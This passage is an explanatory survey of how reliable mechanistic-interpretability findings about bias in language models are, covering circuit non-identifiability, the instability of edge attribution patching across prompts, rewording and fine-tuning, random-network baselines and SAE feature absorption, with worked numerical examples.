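An experiment can pass every check against confounds and still pick out different components when someone repeats it. The results may change with a new sample of prompts, different wording, another model, or further training of the same model. For SAE features, they may also change when the dictionary is retrained.

Much of the evidence on this question concerns edges rather than whole heads. An edge is a connection from one component's output to a later component's input. A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers propose as the source of a behaviour.

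### Two circuits for one behaviour

Repeated experiments can disagree even without noise, because more than one circuit may fit the behaviour. Suppose a small network reads a pronoun and an occupation, and outputs 1 when the pair goes against a stereotype. It has four hidden units, each on (1) or off (0).

| Input | U1: "she" or "nurse" or both | U2: "she" and "nurse" | U3: "she" without "nurse" | U4: "nurse" without "she" | Output |
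|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she, nurse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| she, engineer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| he, nurse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| he, engineer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network computes

s = ½(U1 − U2) + ½(U3 + U4)

and outputs 1 if s is above ¼. Deleting U3 and U4 lowers s from 1 to ½ for the two counter-stereotypical pairs and leaves it at 0 for the others, so no output changes. Deleting U1 and U2 instead has the same result. One researcher could report a circuit with a unit that detects the stereotyped pair "she" and "nurse", and another could report a circuit with no such unit. Both circuits reproduce the network perfectly.

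Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the data can't determine its value. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply this idea to circuits. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, the function in the example above, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 of them reproduced its output perfectly. On average, each of the 85 had 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

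They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that respond to interventions the way the algorithm's intermediate steps should. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

The median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, though the reduction levelled off after four functions. A language model learns far more than four tasks, which may constrain it more, but it also has many more parts. Méloux and colleagues accept that results from toy networks may not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem of multiple explanations disappears in larger models needs to show why.

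A researcher who only wants to reduce a bias can use any circuit whose removal reduces it and does little damage. But a claim that the bias is in these components *rather than others* needs evidence against the alternatives, and showing that a circuit reproduces the behaviour doesn't rule them out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

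### Another sample of prompts

These studies use a graph of GPT-2 small with 32,491 edges, so patching each edge separately is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP), introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the difference between an edge's values on two inputs by a gradient, much like the attribution rule for SAE features. A later version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs.

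An invented example shows why averaging the gradient can help. An edge carries 2 on the biased input and 0 on the control, and the bias measure is F = max(0, a − 1), where a is the edge's value. Patching in the control value lowers F by 1. The gradient at a = 2 is 1, so EAP predicts a drop of 1 × 2 = 2. The average gradient between 2 and 0 is ½, which gives the correct drop, ½ × 2 = 1.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether EAP, EAP-IG and related methods find the same circuit twice. They used three standard tasks unrelated to bias, such as completing a sentence with the right name, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original one with replacement, and repeated the whole search on each. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index:

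J = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one

Two circuits of 300 edges that share 150 have a Jaccard index of 150/450, or 0.33.

The circuits were highly unstable under nearly every change the researchers tried, including new samples, paraphrased prompts and different settings. Noise from the approximations was only part of the cause. For name completion in GPT-2 small, the researchers also computed each edge's exact effect on each prompt, and these effects varied widely. An edge's importance is therefore an average over some set of prompts, not a fixed property of the edge.

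Choosing a circuit magnifies this variation. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.98, and each effect varies independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference between the two measured averages is

√2 / √100 ≈ 0.14

which is seven times the true difference of 0.02. If the circuit has room for only one of these edges, the weaker one gets the place about 44% of the time. Making the true difference as large as two standard errors would take 20,000 prompts.

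Components with large effects should be more stable. Alam got nearly the same map of heads from two halves of the data, and Llama's two best heads for misleading cues stayed the same whichever cue Gupta and colleagues left out. The lower ranks are much less reliable. A study that names the top ten heads or features could repeat the selection on resampled prompts and report how often each one is selected again.

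### Different wording

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, directly tested the effect of wording on bias. They used edge attribution patching (EAP) to rank edges in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 2. One set of prompts covered 224 nationalities in the form "Afghan people are so". The control replaced the nationality with "Emirati", for which they had observed no bias. The score was the total probability of positive words among the model's ten most likely next words. A second set covered 320 professions, with prompts such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded". Its score was the probability of male words.

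They then put "As expected," before the nationality prompts. This barely changed the meaning, but the new top edges overlapped very little with the old ones. For professions, they changed the sentence to "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised". This changed the meaning much more, yet many of the top edges stayed the same.

The nationality bias also changed with the wording. GPT-2 small's continuations were mostly positive for 92 nationalities with the plain prompt and for 141 with "As expected,". In GPT-2 Large, the number fell from 139 to 69, so at least 70 nationalities stopped being mostly positive. Some of the change in edges may therefore reflect a real change in the model's behavior. That explanation is weaker for Llama 2, whose continuations were mostly positive for 216 nationalities with either prompt. The ranking of Llama's "negative" edges used only the other 8.

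Chandna and colleagues also found little or no overlap between the edges for nationality and those for gender, and concluded that models represent different biases in separate, specialised circuits. But in their own test, adding two words to a prompt replaced most of the edges. The two biases were measured with different prompts and different scores, so the lack of overlap can't show that the biases are separate.

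Finally, they patched the top 400 edges in GPT-2 small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama 2, using the edges' values on altered inputs. The table shows the percentage change in nationality bias and in two unrelated abilities, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and recognising names of people and places.

| Model | Prompt | Bias | Grammar | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Plain | −35.9 | −22.6 | −20.4 |
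| GPT-2 small | "As expected," | −30.4 | −18.1 | −12.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | Plain | +8.9 | −3.1 | −6.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | "As expected," | −71.3 | −4.7 | −3.4 |
| Llama 2 | Plain | −9.2 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 | "As expected," | −35.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In GPT-2 Large, the same procedure increased the bias slightly with one wording and removed most of it with the other. The side effects also ranged from serious in GPT-2 small to almost none in Llama 2. For gender, bias fell by 1% to 29%, and neither ability fell by more than 10%. None of these tests patched random edges for comparison, so they don't show whether the losses come from patching edges that matter for bias or from patching hundreds of edges of any kind.

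A claim that a component encodes nationality bias needs evidence from several phrasings of the prompt. So does a claim about an SAE feature selected with a single template, because the feature may respond to that template rather than to the bias.

### After fine-tuning, and in other models

Chandna and colleagues also fine-tuned the models and ranked the edges again. One training set contained positive statements about every country. The other was Shakespeare, which is unrelated to nationality and, they say, left the bias unchanged. The top edges changed noticeably in both cases, so a model can keep a bias while the ranking of the edges behind it changes.

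In an October 2026 follow-up, *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues studied whether models speak more warmly of "us" than of "them". Their prompts named a group, as in "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", and they ranked edges separately for the "we" and "they" versions. They then compared the top 300 edges before and after fine-tuning. Two random sets of 300 from GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would share about 0.9% of their edges (300/32,491), and the expected overlap for the larger models is below 0.1%.

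After training on Shakespeare, GPT-2 small kept 92% of its "we" edges and 88% of its "they" edges. GPT-2 Large kept only 10% of its "they" edges, Llama-2-7B kept 2% of its "we" edges, and Llama-3-8B kept about half of each. After training designed to reduce the bias, GPT-2 small kept 98% of its edges. Llama-3-8B kept none of its "we" edges in the top 300, but it kept 84% of the edges that ranked highest when "we" and "they" prompts were pooled. The two Llama-3-8B results are hard to reconcile unless the "they" prompts mostly determine the pooled ranking.

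These overlaps may exaggerate how much the models changed. In the larger models, they compare only the top 300 of more than half a million edges, so small shifts among nearly tied scores could replace much of the list. Correlating the scores of all edges before and after training would show whether this happened. Neither study appears to report this correlation, or to check how much the list changes without fine-tuning when only the sample of similarly worded prompts is new.

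Edges don't correspond one to one between models with different numbers of layers and heads, but their depths can be compared. The two studies disagree even about the same model, Llama 2. Chandna and colleagues found most of the important edges in layers 0–11 and 30–31, while Prama and colleagues found them in layers 16–23. The studies examined different biases and used different prompts and scores. They apparently also divided the model differently, since one paper counts 1,592,881 edges and the other counts 542,257.

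Some findings carry over between closely related models. L17H24, the head that helps select an answer, was the strongest in both Llama-3 and its successor. Still, anyone who uses a component to monitor or correct a bias should locate it again after each model update.

Prama and colleagues patched random edges as well as the top 1% of edges. The table shows the percentage drop in the bias score and in accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation for a passage.

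| Model | Bias: top edges | Bias: random edges | HellaSwag: top edges | HellaSwag: random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.2 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8 | 5.7 | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.4 | 6.3 | 64.2 | 65.6 |

The top edges mattered more for the bias than random ones, which supports the ranking. But patching random edges hurt HellaSwag performance about as much as patching the top ones, and it hurt the prediction of ordinary text more in all three models. These losses therefore reflect the destructiveness of this kind of patching more than the role of the edges behind the bias. That makes them weak evidence for Prama and colleagues' conclusion that the pathways behind the bias are entangled with general language ability.

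### Moving a head's output to another prompt

A head might top every ranking and still not carry the information its label suggests. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of evidence about a head: removing it harms a behaviour, a probe can read relevant information from its output, restoring its output repairs the harm, and moving its output to another prompt also moves the computation. Most studies of bias heads provide only some of the first three.

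The main example is sums with clock times in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 on average, which divides the probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other kind of task was 0.486. Restoring the normal output of the leading head, L0H0, repaired 82% of the damage when done on the prompt and 6% when done on the answer.

Quirke tested whether L0H0 carries information about which operation to perform, as it appears to, by copying its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. But copying from a control prompt with the same operation as the target raised it by 1.338, so the patch can't have been carrying "addition" specifically. Quirke concludes that the patch moved general context from the prompt. L0H0 is also in the first layer, where heads read vectors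 that no other layer has processed, so it was unlikely to contain a finished decision about the task.

Quirke ran the full test on about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and none showed a clean transfer. This is limited evidence against the heads' roles, because the rest of the target prompt still specifies the original operation, and a few patched heads have to override it. In small models trained for the purpose, Quirke's method found a state that could override the prompt in only one of three training runs. The method recovered known task vectors when the target prompt did not specify the task. Most of the head results lack confidence intervals, and none of the tasks involves bias.

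The same design would suit cue-induced bias well. A researcher could take a head's output from a question where the user wrongly suggests B and patch it into a different question with no suggestion. If the head carries the user's opinion, the model should move towards B. As a control, the researcher could patch in the head's output from a question where B is correct and the user suggests nothing. If that works equally well, the head carries an answer letter, as Chen and colleagues found for the late heads when they swapped the labels. The BiasGym patching test was similar, moving head outputs from prompts about an invented country into an unmodified model, but it had no such control.

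### Findings in random networks

Another way to test a method is to run it on a model that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

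*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews still included components that correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. The correlations would probably vanish after a correction for multiple tests. The probe's success is less accidental, because a random network still gives each word its own vector. The average over a sentence therefore retains some information about which words it contains, and words such as "terrible" help predict the sentiment.

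A probe or SAE feature that separates stereotyped sentences from others could work in the same way. D'Souza's result is some evidence of this, because the probe was as accurate on GPT-2's token embeddings as on its heads. The Dead Salmons paper also cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who found apparently interpretable SAE features in randomly initialised transformers, much as Bricken and colleagues had in their one-layer model. If a feature for "women in caring jobs" also appears in an SAE dictionary for a randomly initialised model, it reflects the words in the text and isn't evidence that training gave the model a stereotype.

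To test for this, a researcher repeats the whole analysis on randomised versions of the model and counts how many give a result at least as strong as the real model's. The p-value formula for random sets of heads applies here too, so 20 versions can be enough. Less drastic changes test narrower claims. Resetting the weights of one block tests whether that block's training matters. Randomly rotating the activations keeps all the information but mixes the individual units, so it tests whether a single neuron or a single entry in a head's output is special.

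Beating a random network is a weak test, by the paper's own account. A feature can pass because the trained model represents gender well, even if the feature plays no part in a biased answer. The comparison is also of little use for ablation, because a fully random model gives no meaningful answers whose bias could be reduced.

### A new dictionary

Unlike attention heads, SAE features also depend on how the SAE's dictionary was trained. The training objective can produce features that don't match the concepts a researcher has in mind, even with unlimited data.

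For example, let g and a be perpendicular directions of length one for "female" and "acting". The word "she" produces the activation g, and "actress" produces g + a. A dictionary with the features g and a rebuilds both words, but it needs two activations of 1 for "actress", which gives a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If the second feature points along g + a instead, the dictionary rebuilds "actress" with a single activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The penalty for "she" is the same in both cases, so training favours the second dictionary, in which the "female" feature does not activate on "actress".

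Researchers call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one's role. This is a problem for ablation because switching off the "female" feature doesn't remove the gender information from "actress". To find such gaps, researchers have to list words that should activate the feature and check which ones don't. Reading the texts that do activate it won't reveal the gaps, because those texts are all about women.

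The size of the dictionary matters for a similar reason. Suppose "she" produces g, "nurse" produces n, and a passage about a female nurse produces g + n. Two features, g and n, can rebuild all three. A dictionary with room for a third feature can add one along g + n, which lowers the loss by 0.59λ whenever the two concepts occur together. A researcher would then find a "female nurse" feature that looks like a stereotype with the larger dictionary but not with the smaller one, even though the language model is the same.

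Training a dictionary also begins from random values, so two runs of the same size may divide up the activations differently. Some properties survive retraining. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and which many researchers suspected were accidents of training. When they removed the directions spanned by these features from the activations of Gemma-2-2B's layer 25 and trained a new dictionary, far fewer dense features appeared. When they instead removed the directions spanned by the same number of ordinary features, dense features came back. They got the same result with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. The dense features therefore reflect something in the model, although the test covers them only as a group and doesn't show that each one returns.

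Sun and colleagues also found features whose meaning seems to depend on the text. A pair of features in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers strengthened one feature or the other while the model wrote, and a language model judged which feature's examples the result resembled. The judge found 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same passage and 71% when they came from other passages. If a feature like this separated biased from unbiased answers in one set of prompts, its label might not apply to another set.

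The two features in such a pair point in nearly opposite directions, so they lie along roughly the same line. Switching off one leaves the other in place. A ranking by AUC could put one near the top and the other near the bottom, and a researcher might then mistakenly report them as a separate "bias feature" and "fairness feature".

A researcher could check a claim that a feature encodes a bias by training a second sparse autoencoder from a new random start and looking for a feature with nearly the same direction. Ablating that feature should have a similar effect on the biased answers. If there is no such feature, the bias may still lie in the same part of the activation space, spread over several features. The researcher could test this by ablating those features together in the second autoencoder and comparing the effect with that of ablating random groups of equally active features.
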